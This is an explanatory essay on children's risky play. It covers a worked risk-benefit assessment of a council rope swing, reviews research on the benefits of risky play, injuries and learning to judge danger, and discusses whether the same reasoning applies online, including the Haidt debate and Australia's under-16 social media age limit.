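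An assessor who avoids scoring can still count things. The London borough of Islington spent about £35,000 a year maintaining sandpits in 11 parks and open spaces. According to Ball and colleagues, the council's records showed no contamination at five of the sites over five months. The council reduced some of the maintenance and saved £20,000 a year. The count showed that part of the spending was unnecessary, though it didn't show how much sand is worth to children.

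### A rope swing over a slope

Suppose a council wants to hang a swing from an oak on a grassy bank. The figures here are invented. The rope is 5 metres long, the seat hangs half a metre above the ground, and the bank drops 1 metre for every 4 metres across.

The ground falls away beneath the rider, which is the main attraction. Older children who are bored with the rest of the park would come for it. They would learn to judge how hard to push off and would have to take turns. The council expects 20,000 rides a year. It also hopes to draw children away from a dying tree nearby, where they keep hanging their own ropes.

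The slope also makes falls worse. If the seat swings out to an angle θ:

Fall height = seat height at rest + rise of the seat + drop of the ground

= 0.5 + 5 × (1 − cos θ) + (5 × sin θ) ÷ 4

A child who sits down and lifts their feet might swing out to 30 degrees, where the seat is 1.8 metres above the ground. A hard push from a friend could raise the seat to 2.8 metres, at 45 degrees. The team has to use the higher figure because anyone could predict the push. That is just within the 3-metre limit, but far above the 1.5 metres Britain allows over grass.

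Some precautions need no weighing. LtL warns about obstacles at the bottom of a slope and about ropes that could wrap around a child's body. The council therefore removes a stump at the foot of the bank. It also replaces the rope with a sleeved chain, which is hard to loop, and pays a specialist to check the branch.

That leaves two possible controls. The council could cover the landing area with rubber matting that has passed an impact test for falls of 2.8 metres. Or it could hang a shorter swing, with a 3-metre chain, over level ground. The highest fall would then be 1.4 metres, so grass would be a sufficient surface.

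| | No further control | Matting on the bank | Shorter swing on level ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides a year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| Broken arms | 2 a year | 2 a year | 1 every 2 years |
| Serious head injuries | 1 in 40 years | 1 in 200 years | 1 in 500 years |
| Cost | None | £4,000 | £1,000 |
| What children lose | Nothing | Very little | The drop beneath them |

The example assumes that matting protects heads but not arms, since the standard impact test concerns head injuries.

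The council lays the matting because it prevents four-fifths of the serious head injuries and takes almost nothing away from the ride. It keeps the swing on the bank because moving it to level ground would prevent 1.5 broken arms a year but lose 12,000 rides, or 8,000 rides for each broken arm prevented. Half of that reduction in broken arms would come from children using the swing less. At 20,000 rides a year, the swing on level ground would still cause 1.25 broken arms.

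So the council has decided that 8,000 exciting rides are worth more than preventing one broken arm. A parent might disagree, but can at least see what the council weighed. The decision also depends on the place. Ball and colleagues suggest that one or two broken limbs a year might be acceptable on popular equipment in a busy play space, but more of a concern in a small, quiet one.

Under the matrix, moving the swing would instead look like the better choice. If two broken arms a year count as "likely" and one every two years as "possible", moving the swing lowers the rating for broken arms from red to amber. The matting doesn't change the rating for serious head injuries, which is amber both before and after because they are "unlikely" and "major".

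But the written judgement can also miss how risk adds up across many swings. If a council puts up a hundred swings, each expected to cause one serious head injury in 200 years, it should expect one such injury every two years. An assessor who considers each swing separately could find each risk extremely low and approve all hundred without noticing the total.

The council should also write down in advance what would change its mind. If the true average is two broken arms a year, five or more would happen by chance in only about one year in twenty, so five would be a good reason to reconsider the site. A year without any would prove little, since that would happen by chance about one year in seven. If the branch weakens, the council should close the swing immediately, however popular it is.

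The benefits could also turn out smaller than expected. If there were only 8,000 rides a year on the bank, the council would have much less reason to accept the extra danger. If children kept hanging ropes from the dying tree, one of the council's original arguments would have failed.

### The lack of a common unit

One objection is that nobody can show that 8,000 rides are worth a broken arm. ISO acknowledges that there is no common scale for comparing risks and benefits. Money could provide one. Ball and colleagues note that governments use it to assess medical provision and large public works, but they consider such calculations too complex for everyday decisions about play. They also don't think some benefits, such as greater self-confidence, can be measured in money.

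ISO says the assessment "involves judgment and is based on clear values and understandings". Whoever carries it out decides, in light of the objectives, how much risk is acceptable and what the minimum benefit should be. Eager adds that the assessment may be subjective because good figures on benefits are rare, so Eager thinks it is important to follow the standard's guidelines, including those on the team of three and its trained leader.

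This is a good enough answer for many decisions. The team needs no common unit to decide on removing the stump, which makes the swing safer and takes nothing away from the children, and it hardly needs one for the matting. But moving the swing would remove danger and benefit together. For a control like that, the team can work out what trade it is making, but it can't tell from the procedure whether the trade is right, because three designers and managers who all like adventurous playgrounds might agree easily and still be wrong.

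ISO notes that risks and benefits may fall on different people. This matters less on a playground than in medical research, because the children who might fall are also the ones who enjoy the swing. But the benefits of 8,000 rides are spread over many children, while only one child breaks an arm. Eager recommends weighing the benefits to the whole group against all the risks, though this does little to explain to that child's parents why the risk was acceptable.

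Whether a playground's risk is worth accepting also depends on how its equipment benefits children. Fun is a benefit, and Ball and colleagues count it as one, but the case for accepting broken arms is much stronger if the swing also teaches children to judge danger.

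## Does risky play benefit children, and how?

Risky play probably benefits children, but the measured benefits are small. The most consistent finding is that children whose parents let them go out alone are more active. In interviews, children, parents and teachers describe much wider benefits, such as confidence and better judgement of danger, but researchers have struggled to confirm these with measurements. The most important question for the swing on the bank is whether playing with danger teaches children to handle it. Few studies have tested this directly, and their results are mixed.

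### What the reviews found

In the fullest review, published in *PLOS ONE* in October 2026, Ramsden and colleagues rated 18 of 74 studies (24%) as high quality. Fourteen of those 18 used interviews or other qualitative methods. Only four of the 48 purely quantitative studies were rated high quality. The rest often failed to account for other differences between the children, or used weak statistics.

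The measured effects were consistently small. Most researchers measured play and health at a single point in time, so they can't tell whether risky play made children healthier or healthier children chose riskier play. Only five studies followed children over time. Five other papers report randomised trials, but judging by their samples, they describe three trials, in Sydney, New Zealand and Nova Scotia.

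The studies were too varied to combine into one estimate, so Ramsden and colleagues counted how many statistically significant results in each paper favoured risky play and how many went against it. This method gives a tiny effect the same weight as a large one, and a study of 30 children the same weight as a study of 3,000. The reviewers then compared the counts with the qualitative findings and graded each combination.

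| Outcome | Risky play in general | Settings that allow risk | Rough-and-tumble play | Going out without an adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | Benefit (moderate) | Benefit (moderate) | Insufficient | Benefit (high) |
| Mental health | Benefit (high) | Benefit (high) | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| Aggression | Insufficient | Insufficient | Harm (low) | Not graded |
| Social skills | Benefit (high) | Benefit (moderate) | Insufficient | Benefit (low) |
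| Thinking and learning | Benefit (low) | Benefit (moderate) | Insufficient | Not graded |
| Risk competence | Benefit (moderate) | Benefit (moderate) | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| Injury | Benefit (low) | Benefit (low) | Insufficient | Not graded |

A "high" grade means that the measurements and the interviews point in the same direction, not that the benefit is large or certain. The high grade for social skills, for example, rests on two quantitative studies, which together included 108 children, and two qualitative studies. The reviewers include Sandseter, Brussoni and Dodd, whose own studies and theories are part of the evidence.

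The best evidence concerns physical activity. Of the 23 studies that measured it, 18 found that children with more risky play were more active. Thirteen of those 18 looked at independent mobility, the freedom to travel and play in public places without an adult. The extra activity is a real benefit, but these mobility studies are weak evidence about climbing or jumping, since a child who is allowed to walk to a friend's house will walk more.

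Results were mixed for playgrounds and other settings that allow more risk. Three studies found more activity or other physical benefits, three found less, and two found no consistent difference. Ramsden and colleagues suggest that the motion sensors many researchers use don't properly register climbing, lifting and carrying, and that children may slow down to deal with a risk carefully. Both explanations are plausible, but if the sensors miss that much activity, nobody yet has good measurements of the physical benefit.

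The mental health studies link risky play in general to greater well-being, self-control and self-esteem, but only one of them compared a group given extra risky play with a group that was not. In Dodd and others' survey of 2,346 children, risky play was linked to better mental health only in lower-income families. In Hong Kong, however, children who were allowed to cross roads alone were less happy on the way to school than those who walked with an adult, apparently because children liked the company.

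Rough-and-tumble play is the main exception to the favourable findings. Twelve studies tended to link more play fighting with more aggression, though only one found the link consistently across its comparisons. In two studies the link appeared only among children whose classmates rejected them, and in two others only among those whose fathers were less dominant when wrestling with them. Most of the studies are of low quality, and half date from before 2000. Ramsden and colleagues suspect that some observers mistook play fighting for real fighting, which is easy to do without looking for signs that both children are enjoying it. Aggressive children may also like wrestling more.

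Brussoni and colleagues had taken a more favourable view in 2015. In *What is the Relationship between Risky Outdoor Play and Health in Children?*, they concluded that rough-and-tumble play did not increase aggression, and that increased risky play did more for children's health than avoiding it. They reviewed only 18 studies, one of them a randomised trial, and rated the evidence as "very low" to "moderate" in quality. One author was from a natural-playground company.

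By 2026 researchers had published about three times as much, but Ramsden and colleagues were more cautious. They wrote that the gaps in the evidence and its quality rule out firm conclusions, and that researchers should use the associations to generate hypotheses rather than to establish causes. Brussoni and Sandseter worked on both reviews, so the change in tone did not come from sceptics replacing enthusiasts.

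### Injuries

Ramsden and colleagues found only one quantitative study of injuries that met their criteria. Cho and colleagues used a questionnaire to study the play and injuries of 862 children aged three to five. Children who tried more kinds of risky play had more injuries, although the difference was slight among children with good self-control.

The review nevertheless grades the evidence on injury as mildly favourable to risky play. Its grading rules treat a single study as insufficient, so the one study that measured injuries had no effect on the grade. The grade was based on the interviews, and in most of them people described injuries as minor or no more common than usual.

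Studies are scarce partly because the reviewers had a sensible rule that an injury study must state how many children had been exposed to the danger. The British hospital figures lacked that number, and interviews don't supply it either. Spencer, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Early childhood educator perceptions of risky play*, held 15 focus groups with staff from 11 childcare centres in Nova Scotia, where researchers had added rope, crates, tyres and other loose materials to the outdoor space. Many staff had become more relaxed about risk, and one said "it's risky but it's not usually that bad".

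This is good evidence about how the staff felt but poor evidence about how often children got hurt, because people who have become comfortable with bumps and scrapes may pay less attention to them. One staff member also complained about having to write up "any mark" on a child. If the centres kept those reports, someone could have counted them to estimate how often children got hurt.

The Sydney trial was so small, and serious injuries are so rare, that it could hardly have detected a change in them. Its researchers reported one incident that needed medical attention, which was no more than usual. At the rate recorded on Toronto's wood-fibre playgrounds, we would expect about 0.06 broken arms from falls off equipment among 221 children in 13 weeks. Even if the new materials had made such injuries ten times as common, the trial could easily have recorded none.

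The 2015 review relied on a much larger study for its statement that equipment height is unrelated to fractures. The study's 25,782 pupils had 57 playground fractures in one school year. About 58% came from falls of 1.5 metres or less, 33% from falls of between 1.5 and 2 metres, and 9% from higher falls. No child had a serious head or spine injury.

But these percentages can't show whether height matters without data on how much time children spend at each height. If children spent only a tenth of their climbing time above 1.5 metres, yet had 42% of their fractures there, those heights would be about six and a half times as dangerous per minute as lower ones. The study does show that fractures were rare overall, at about one for every 450 pupils a year.

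### Three school and childcare trials

Bold, healthy children may choose riskier play, which is a problem for most of this research but one that randomised trials address. The researchers could not ethically order some children to take risks or stop others from playing, so they changed some playgrounds and compared them with playgrounds left as they were.

| | Sydney | New Zealand | Nova Scotia |
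|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 221, aged 5–7 | 840, aged 6–9 | 197, aged 3–5 |
| Main change | Loose materials and sessions for adults | More challenge, fewer rules and loose materials | Loose materials |
| Measured benefit | 1.8 more minutes of brisk activity a day at break | Happier at school after two years | None found in movement skills |
| No measured benefit | Activity over the whole day, social skills | Physical activity, weight, social outcomes | Movement skills |

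*The Sydney playground project*, the protocol for the Sydney trial, describes an attempt to increase children's physical activity, social skills and resilience. The investigators randomly assigned whole schools and, for 13 weeks, put recycled objects with no obvious purpose, such as tyres and milk crates, in some of the schools' playgrounds. Parents and teachers attended two-hour sessions about the benefits of letting children do things with uncertain outcomes.

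In the schools that received the materials, children's moderate or vigorous activity during breaks rose from 10.8 minutes a day before the trial to 11.2 afterwards. In the comparison schools, it fell from 11.4 to 10.0. Most of the 1.8-minute difference therefore came from the decline in the comparison schools. Without the materials, activity may have fallen in all the schools, for example because of the weather, but the effect is too small to base much on.

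Children with the new materials also spent about two minutes less a day sitting or standing still at break, but they were no more active than the others over the whole day. The difference at break was still there two years later among the children the researchers measured again.

Teachers in an earlier, smaller study by some of the same researchers said that children became more sociable, creative and resilient. When the researchers measured social skills in the full trial, they found no significant benefit. Teachers may have noticed something the tests missed, but they also knew about the new materials, which may have influenced what they saw.

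Schools in the New Zealand trial changed more. They added risk and challenge, reduced their rules and introduced loose materials, according to *Perceived Barriers and Facilitators of Adventurous Play in Schools*, a review of interview studies. Children were happier at school after two years, though not after one. The changes did not affect their weight, and Ramsden and colleagues class the trial's result for physical activity as unfavourable.

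One New Zealand principal told researchers that the school had less bullying and conflict, needed fewer teachers on duty and had stopped running a time-out space. The trial showed no significant effect on social outcomes. The principal may well be right about that school, but the trial is better evidence of what other schools should expect.

A head teacher could reasonably conclude from these trials that adding loose materials is cheap, makes breaks slightly more active and may make children happier. The trials are weaker evidence about the effect of risk itself. A pile of tyres is new and interesting as well as risky, and the Sydney and New Zealand schools changed the adults' behaviour at the same time. Nobody can tell from the results whether children would have gained as much from something equally new but safe.

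### Learning to judge danger

Risk competence is the ability to notice, judge and handle danger. Ramsden and colleagues use a model with three parts: willingness to take a risk, assessing it, and handling it physically. Willingness differs from the other two because a child can be very willing to take risks but bad at judging danger.

Observers have described many cases of children who seem to handle risk competently. A teacher at a Canadian forest kindergarten described children who check the ground below a tree for anything they might land on and wiggle the low branches to see whether they will hold. A New Zealand principal recalled that after a rolling tyre knocked a child over, all the others learned to look out for tyres. These accounts are believable, but they don't show whether children who play this way end up better at judging danger than other children.

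In a study of 76 children aged four to six, Lavrysen and others tested whether risky play helps children detect and deal with risks. One group had 14 weeks of risky play at school and the other did not, though the researchers did not assign the groups at random. The first group improved on a computer test of detecting risks, but the researchers found no benefit when they observed how competently children dealt with risks in the playground.

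In the 2015 review, Brussoni and colleagues summarised the same study as showing that children "improved their risk detection and competence", which leaves out the playground result. That result is important because children need to be able to avoid real falls, which takes more than scoring well on a computer test. It isn't conclusive, because 76 children are too few to reveal a modest improvement and competence is hard to rate by watching. The study is the only quantitative test of risk competence in the 2026 review, and it found an improvement on the computer test but none in the playground.

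Researchers have also used virtual reality to test the idea. *Kids who take risks at play make faster, smarter decisions in traffic* (2026), a summary from the University of British Columbia, describes a study in which 424 children aged 7 to 11 wore headsets in a gym. Of these children, 361 were Norwegian and 63 were Canadian (Dolan, 2026, *Risky play helps children develop real-world safety skills*).

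In one task, the children had three minutes to explore a virtual set of beams and pillars up to 1.5 metres high. The researchers scored how fast each child moved, how long they spent on the highest parts and how often they stepped onto the difficult pillars. In the other task, the children had to cross a cycle path and a road six times. The virtual vehicles moved at 5 metres a second, and the traffic thinned the longer a child waited.

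The children spent an average of 107 seconds in total judging the traffic over six crossings. Those with the highest score for risk-taking on the beams took about 68 seconds less than those with the lowest. They were no more likely to be hit or to have a near miss, defined as crossing within 0.8 seconds of a vehicle. Since the traffic was heavier early on, they seem to have had some skill at finding safe gaps that more hesitant children let pass.

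Bolder children were faster but no safer. They also fell off the beams more often, and each extra point on the score raised the odds of a fall by 78%. Only 27% of all the children crossed safely every time.

The study also measured how willing children were to take risks on one day, not how much risky play they had done in their lives. A child who is confident, or used to video games, might climb high and cross quickly without having learned either from play. The study can't show learning, because it didn't follow any child over time. Queen Maud University College's *Kids who take risks at play make faster, smarter decisions in traffic* (2026) nevertheless reports that Sandseter, the project's leader, thinks the results show children learning through play to judge and handle risk.

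The project's protocol, *Virtual Risk Management*, states more cautiously that applying laboratory results to real life might be an inappropriate leap. Virtual traffic is still useful, since no ethics board would let researchers send children into real traffic. A stronger study would give some children months of extra risky play and then compare their road crossings with those of other children.

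### Losing fear

Risky play may also make children less afraid. *Adventurous Play as a Mechanism for Reducing Risk for Childhood Anxiety* (Dodd and Lester, 2021) describes Sandseter and Kennair's 2011 theory that the thrill of risky play draws young children towards things they normally fear, such as heights and being separated from their parents. As they climb a little higher and nothing terrible happens, the fear fades. Exposure therapy for phobias works in much the same way, except that a therapist arranges the steps.

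If the theory is right, playing at heights should reduce fear of heights, and wandering off should reduce fear of separation. There is some evidence for the second prediction. Dodd and Lester cite a study in which children who spent more planned time away from a caregiver between the ages of three and five later had fewer symptoms of separation anxiety. However, those separations were not necessarily play, and parents may be more willing to leave a child who copes well.

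The evidence on heights comes from Dunedin, New Zealand, where researchers have followed about 1,000 people since birth. In *Evidence for a non-associative model of the acquisition of a fear*, Poulton, Davies and colleagues (1998) examined whether bad falls make people afraid of heights. Parents reported falls that needed medical attention, and the researchers counted those that caused a fracture, dislocation, cut or head injury. At 18, participants answered questions about whether they had a strong, unreasonable fear of heights.

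| Serious fall between ages 5 and 9 | Afraid of heights at 18 | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 60 | 1.7% |
| No | 102 | 789 | 12.9% |

Only one of the 60 children who fell was afraid of heights at 18, when about eight would be expected if falls made no difference. Supporters of risky play often read this as a sign that rough experience protects children from fear, a possibility Poulton and colleagues also considered.

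The researchers also offered an explanation that reverses cause and effect. Children with little fear of heights may climb more and therefore fall more, and they may still be unafraid at 18. The data can't separate the two explanations, because nobody measured the children's fear before they fell.

Other comparisons in the same study give less support to a protective effect. Children who fell between the ages of five and nine were about as likely to fear heights at 11 (7.4%) as those who did not (6.7%). Falls before the age of five made no significant difference at 11 or 18. The difference in severe fear at 18 was too small to rule out chance. None of the 60 had a full phobia, but only 13 of the 936 people questioned did, and at that rate fewer than one case would be expected among 60. Some of the falls were from stairs, windows and ladders, and may not have happened during play.

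The Dunedin study is more convincing on its original question, where it found that a serious fall in childhood doesn't usually leave a lasting fear of heights. *Visual height intolerance and acrophobia* (Kapfhammer, Fitz and colleagues, 2016) offers some contrary evidence. Among 574 Germans who were uncomfortable with heights, the 128 who met the criteria for a phobia reported more traumatic events at its onset. They may have remembered such events because they were looking for a cause, but the sample has far more people with phobias than the Dunedin one. Both findings could be true if a bad experience is harmless for most people but starts a phobia in a few.

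Evidence from infants complicates the theory further. According to *The role of locomotion in psychological development*, babies are not wary of heights at first. For a while after learning to crawl, many would go over the edge of a bed if their mothers didn't stop them. Wariness seems to develop as they gain experience of moving around. So experience may first create a useful fear and later reduce it, and more exposure to danger doesn't always mean less fear.

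Dodd and Lester extend the theory from particular phobias to anxiety in general. They suggest that a child who is halfway up a tree with a pounding heart can learn several things:

- Fear is manageable, so the child expects to cope next time.
- Not knowing what will happen is bearable and sometimes fun.
- A racing heart can be a sign of excitement and doesn't mean that something is badly wrong.

Anxious children tend to lack these expectations. They also avoid what frightens them, so they never find out that they could have coped. Treatments that help anxious children face their fears are effective, which makes the proposed mechanism credible. Young primates offer a looser parallel. They chase each other and leap between branches in ways that seem to put them briefly out of control, and some biologists think this trains them to stay calm when something unexpected happens.

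Dodd and Lester expect adventurous play to have only a small effect on anxiety, which has many causes, and they don't propose it as a treatment. They think it may reduce phobias and general worry more than social anxiety. They also say the idea is probably most relevant to children who grow up in relative safety, not to those who already face constant danger.

A harder problem is that the children who might benefit most are the least likely to take part. If timid children stay on the ground while confident ones climb, a survey would find that climbers are less anxious even if climbing had not reduced their anxiety. To test the model properly, researchers would have to encourage timid children to play more adventurously and measure their anxiety over several years. The school trials come closest, but the New Zealand finding concerns happiness rather than anxiety.

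### Four conditions for learning

These theories assume that children learn from danger by climbing, noticing what happens and adjusting. The theories and studies imply four conditions for this kind of learning, though none of the trials varied them separately.

| Condition | Climbing a frame | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The child can perceive the danger | The drop is visible | A bolt is loose inside a joint |
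| The child sets the level | The child stops at a comfortable height | A friend pushes the swing too high |
| Feedback is prompt and readable | A foot slips as soon as it is badly placed | Sunburn appears hours after the child should have moved into the shade |
| The child can recover from failure | A bruise heals and the child climbs again | A fall causes permanent brain damage |

Children can't practise judging a danger they don't know is there. They can still learn about it after someone gets hurt, as the New Zealand pupils did with the tyre. Knowing about the danger beforehand lets them learn without anyone having to get hurt, and choose whether to take the risk.

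*Beyond Scraped Knees*, which draws on interviews with 17 five-year-olds and 11 of their parents, reports that the children recognised physical risks more readily than emotional, social or intellectual ones. They could imagine falling, but were less aware that someone might laugh at them or turn them away. The sample is tiny, but if the pattern is general, it matters for any product that could cause psychological harm, including AI systems.

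Letting children set their own level of risk matters because the same branch can be dull for one child and terrifying for another. A researcher in Ireland heard an eight-year-old describe standing on the lowest branch of a tree as "scary" and "exciting", while a seven-year-old went straight to the top and called it easy. No adult could have picked one height that suited both. In the virtual playground described in *Movement Variability and Perceived Motor Competence in Children*, the children chose how high to go and were told only not to fall off.

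Children don't always choose well. Cho's finding suggests that children with poor self-control get hurt more when they try many kinds of risky play, and a very anxious child may choose to do nothing. Adults can help without taking over. One educator in the focus groups by Spencer and colleagues had replaced "be careful" with questions such as "what would happen if you step your foot there?" Therapists who treat anxious children also plan the steps with them, so the child doesn't have to decide everything alone. The theories rule out a level of danger that someone else imposes and the child cannot stop.

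Feedback has to be prompt and clear enough for children to connect it with what they did. Dolan describes a "perception-action loop", in which children repeatedly read their surroundings, move and correct their movements. A climber whose foot slips knows immediately which foothold was bad. The virtual playground was built to imitate this. *Distinct clusters of movement entropy in children's exploration* explains that a recorded voice tells children when they have fallen, and the software then lets them return to the start.

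Prompt feedback can still mislead. A child who runs across a road without looking usually arrives safely, just as a careful child would, and may conclude that running across was a good idea. Adults have to explain the danger, because only a collision would make it obvious. Children learn much better from experience on a climbing frame, where poor technique usually causes a wobble before it causes a fall.

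Children benefit from failure when they recover from it. A child who falls off a climbing frame, gets up and tries another way has learned something, but one who never returns may only have learned to avoid the frame, and according to Dodd and Lester, avoidance keeps fear going. Teachers in the small study that preceded the Sydney trial noticed that children who fell became more likely to pick themselves up and carry on playing than to cry. Judging by the Dunedin figures, even quite serious injuries rarely leave a lasting fear of heights, but the child also has to recover physically.

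Whether a child recovers from a mistake can also depend on other children. In the studies that Brussoni and colleagues reviewed in 2015, play fighting was more likely to turn into real aggression among children whose classmates disliked them than among popular children. A popular child who pushes too hard can probably apologise and rejoin the game, but a rejected child may not be allowed back.

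## Has this reasoning been applied to children's lives online?

This reasoning has been only partly applied to children's lives online. Around 2011, European researchers began to argue that going online, like cycling, exposes children to dangers that usually don't end in harm, and that adults who restrict it take something away from them. But researchers have barely tested whether children learn to handle online dangers by meeting them, which is the most important claim in the playground argument. Meanwhile, Australia has required large social media platforms since December 2025 to keep under-16s from holding accounts, and the early results mostly show how hard this is to enforce.

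### Exposure and harm

Work on children's internet safety, like work on playground safety, began with an effort to remove dangers. Livingstone, Mascheroni and Staksrud (2017), in *European research on children's internet use*, recall a period of moral panic and censorious policy-making that led to the European Commission's first Internet Action Plan of 1999–2002. EU Kids Online, the research network whose work they review, began in 2006 and tried to clarify what people were afraid of.

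Sonia Livingstone, a psychologist at the London School of Economics who led the network, distinguished risk from harm, which the public debate had conflated. In *Online Risk and Harm in Childhood*, a 2011 lecture, she defined risk as a calculation based on the probability and likely consequences of harm, and harm as a distinct outcome that researchers can measure objectively or by asking the child. For example, two twelve-year-olds might get the same cruel message, and one blocks the sender and forgets about it while the other is harmed and stops sleeping. CO:RE's *The 4Cs* (2021), a classification of online risks from a European research project, likewise notes that many protective and vulnerability factors come between risk and harm.

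In a 2011 passage quoted in NetFamilyNews' *Timely for Safer Internet Day*, the network's own researchers compared everyday online activities to riding a bike or crossing the road. They wrote that harm was "far from inevitable – indeed, it is fairly rare".

Livingstone's definition of risk is close to the one in safety standards, but the network's surveys use the word for experiences such as seeing pornography, being bullied or having contact with strangers. In the vocabulary of standards, these are exposures to a hazard. The difference matters because researchers who study children online have plenty of data on exposure and very little on injury, whereas researchers who study cycling can start from a count of injured cyclists. The number of children exposed to a hazard online doesn't measure how many are harmed, just as the number who use climbing frames doesn't measure how many break an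 arm.

### What the European surveys found

EU Kids Online has run three large surveys. The 2020 report used data collected between autumn 2017 and summer 2019, and the 2026 report used data from April 2025 to April 2026.

| Published | Children | Countries | Bothered or upset by something online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 25,142, aged 9–16 | 25 | 12% |
| 2020 | 25,101, aged 9–16 | 19 | 7% in the past month |
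| 2026 | 28,465, aged 10–16 | 19 | 23% in the past month |

The 12% comes from an early release covering 23,420 of the children, and it is not comparable with the later figures, which cover only the past month. LSE's *EU Kids Online 2020 finds more risk to children online* (2020) still said the second survey found more risk but not always more harm.

That is harder to say of the third. EU Kids Online (2026) reports that the share of children upset in the past month has more than tripled, and that only 48% feel safe online. The two surveys covered somewhat different countries, and the newer one left out nine-year-olds. But leaving them out can't explain the rise. If nine-year-olds made up an eighth of the earlier sample and none of them had been upset, removing them would have raised the earlier figure only from 7% to 8%. Children may have become more willing to say that something upset them,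 or the internet may have become nastier.

Whether a child is upset is an imperfect measure of harm. In the 2026 survey, 39% of children had come across content about ways to be very thin. A child frightened by a violent video will probably say so, but one drawn to dieting advice may not find it upsetting and could be harmed more. The survey question works best for harm that a child notices and dislikes, much as a hospital count works best for injuries that need a doctor.

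The other main finding is that children who do more online learn and socialise more there, but also meet more of the things that worry adults. EU Kids Online used the 25-country survey to ask whether parents could reduce the risks without reducing the opportunities. Children whose parents restricted their internet use ran into less pornography, less bullying and fewer strangers. However, the restrictions worked by limiting internet use in general, so these children also had fewer chances to learn, communicate, take part and have fun.

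This is the same trade-off as lowering a climbing frame to one metre. The same information is also missing, because the survey counted exposures and activities but didn't measure how much harm the restriction prevented or how much the lost activities were worth. Parents may also have been stricter with children they already considered sensible or vulnerable, and a single survey can't separate that from the effects of the restriction.

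### Does meeting trouble online teach children to cope?

Some researchers argued that safety policy should aim for "online resilience", the ability to deal with a bad experience online and recover from it. Like the playground claim about risk competence, this approach predicts that children who meet manageable trouble, with an adult to turn to, will handle later trouble better than children whom adults have kept away from it.

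In *A Shared Responsibility* (2014), Andrew Przybylski and colleagues asked British teenagers about their online experiences, digital skills and parents. Teenagers with supportive parents tended to report more resilience, and those whose parents heavily restricted their internet use tended to have weaker digital skills. The researchers questioned the teenagers only once, so they can't tell whether restriction held back skills or parents restricted teenagers who were already struggling.

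Pamela Wisniewski and colleagues came closer to observing how teenagers cope. For *Dear Diary* (2016), American teenagers kept weekly diaries of their risky experiences online for two months. Many of the incidents were minor, and the teenagers often dealt with them on their own. In an earlier survey, *Resilience Mitigates the Negative Effects of Adolescent Internet Addiction and Online Risk Exposure* (2015), Wisniewski and others found that exposure to online risk was associated with fewer bad feelings in teenagers who scored high on a resilience questionnaire.

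These findings count against the assumption that every exposure does damage. But the 2015 survey suggests that resilience teenagers already had softened the effect of exposure, not that exposure made them resilient. None of these studies gave some teenagers more exposure than others and then checked who coped better, so they leave open whether exposure builds the ability to cope. The small playground study of risk competence at least had a comparison group.

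There are also reasons to expect children to learn less online. A rude message in a group chat meets most of the conditions that let children learn from a climbing frame, but a recommendation feed meets few of them. The 2026 survey found that children's understanding of how algorithms shape what they see lags behind their technical skills, which means many of them cannot perceive this danger. The feed, rather than the child, also largely sets the level of risk. Any harm to sleep or body image builds up over weeks, so the child has no single moment to learn from. A child may also never get back an embarrassing picture that classmates have shared.

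### Haidt and the critics

The American social psychologist Jonathan Haidt accepts the playground argument but rejects its extension to social media. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), he argues that adults have protected children too much outdoors and too little online. In his account, children lost the free play that would have taught them to manage fear and conflict, and smartphones then took up their remaining time. He blames this combination for the decline in teenagers' mental health since the early 2010s, and recommends more independence outdoors and no social media before 16.

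The position is consistent only if the two kinds of danger differ in a way that matters. Haidt argues that mistakes in play usually do little harm, while a mistake on social media can be public and lasting. That is plausible, but it fits some online activity much better than the rest. A quarrel between two friends in a private chat, for example, does about as little harm as a quarrel in a park.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, is one of the most prominent critics. She argued in a 2024 review of the book in *Nature* that Haidt had mistaken correlation for cause. Teenagers who are already unhappy may use social media more, or differently, and mental health may have declined for other reasons.

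The critics' best evidence is the weak correlation between social media use and symptoms such as anxiety and depression. Coast FM's *There's one big problem with Australia's social media ban* reports that a 2024 analysis by University of Cambridge scientists, covering 143 studies and 1,094,890 adolescents, found a correlation between 0.08 and 0.12. A correlation of 0.1 would make social media use a poor predictor of which teenagers have symptoms. If use and symptoms both follow a normal distribution, about 53% of teenagers with above-average use would have above-average symptoms, compared with 47% of the others.

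A weak average association can still hide a large effect on a few children, or a relationship that isn't a straight line. According to AdNews' *No access to social media might be as harmful as excessive use* (2026), researchers at Adelaide University linked moderate use to better well-being than either heavy use or none. If both extremes go with lower well-being, a simple correlation will understate the connection. The finding is some evidence against a complete ban, but teenagers who use no social media are unusual and may be isolated for other reasons.

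The strongest causal evidence for Haidt's side comes from Facebook's early years, when it reached American colleges at different times. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, found that students' mental health worsened after Facebook arrived at their college. This design answers much of Odgers's objection, but the students were adults and Facebook was then a very different product.

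Recent Australian work gives some support to an age limit. AusSMC's *How social media was impacting the mental health of young Aussies* (2026) describes a study, begun in 2012, that found the greatest risk to mental health among younger adolescents. The researchers said the results support policies to reduce use. Gilbert (2026), in *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health*, reports research suggesting that parents, schools and the age at which children start may matter as much as restricting access. Children who start early may also differ from others in how closely their parents supervise them, for example, so the age itself may not be the cause.

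Haidt and Odgers disagree less about what to do with the platforms themselves. Odgers told Smithsonian Magazine, in *Australia's Social Media Ban for Teens May Not Be the Best Solution*, that people should ask how to design online spaces that are "safe, effective, engaging and supportive". Playground reformers made a similar choice when they fixed loose bolts but kept equipment high. The same approach online would mean removing features that do children no good and leaving the rest.

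### Australia's age limit

Australia's law took effect on 10 December 2025. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, lists ten platforms covered by the law, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. The law excludes online games and messaging services such as WhatsApp, and parents can't waive it. Companies must take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts, but children and parents face no penalty. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) gives the maximum fine as A$49.5 million and reports that the government announced plans in June to double it.

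Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. The results from surveys of children look less impressive. The official evaluation, the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the law began and again about three months after.

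| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Parent unaware of the child's social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Child thinks most children of the same age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |

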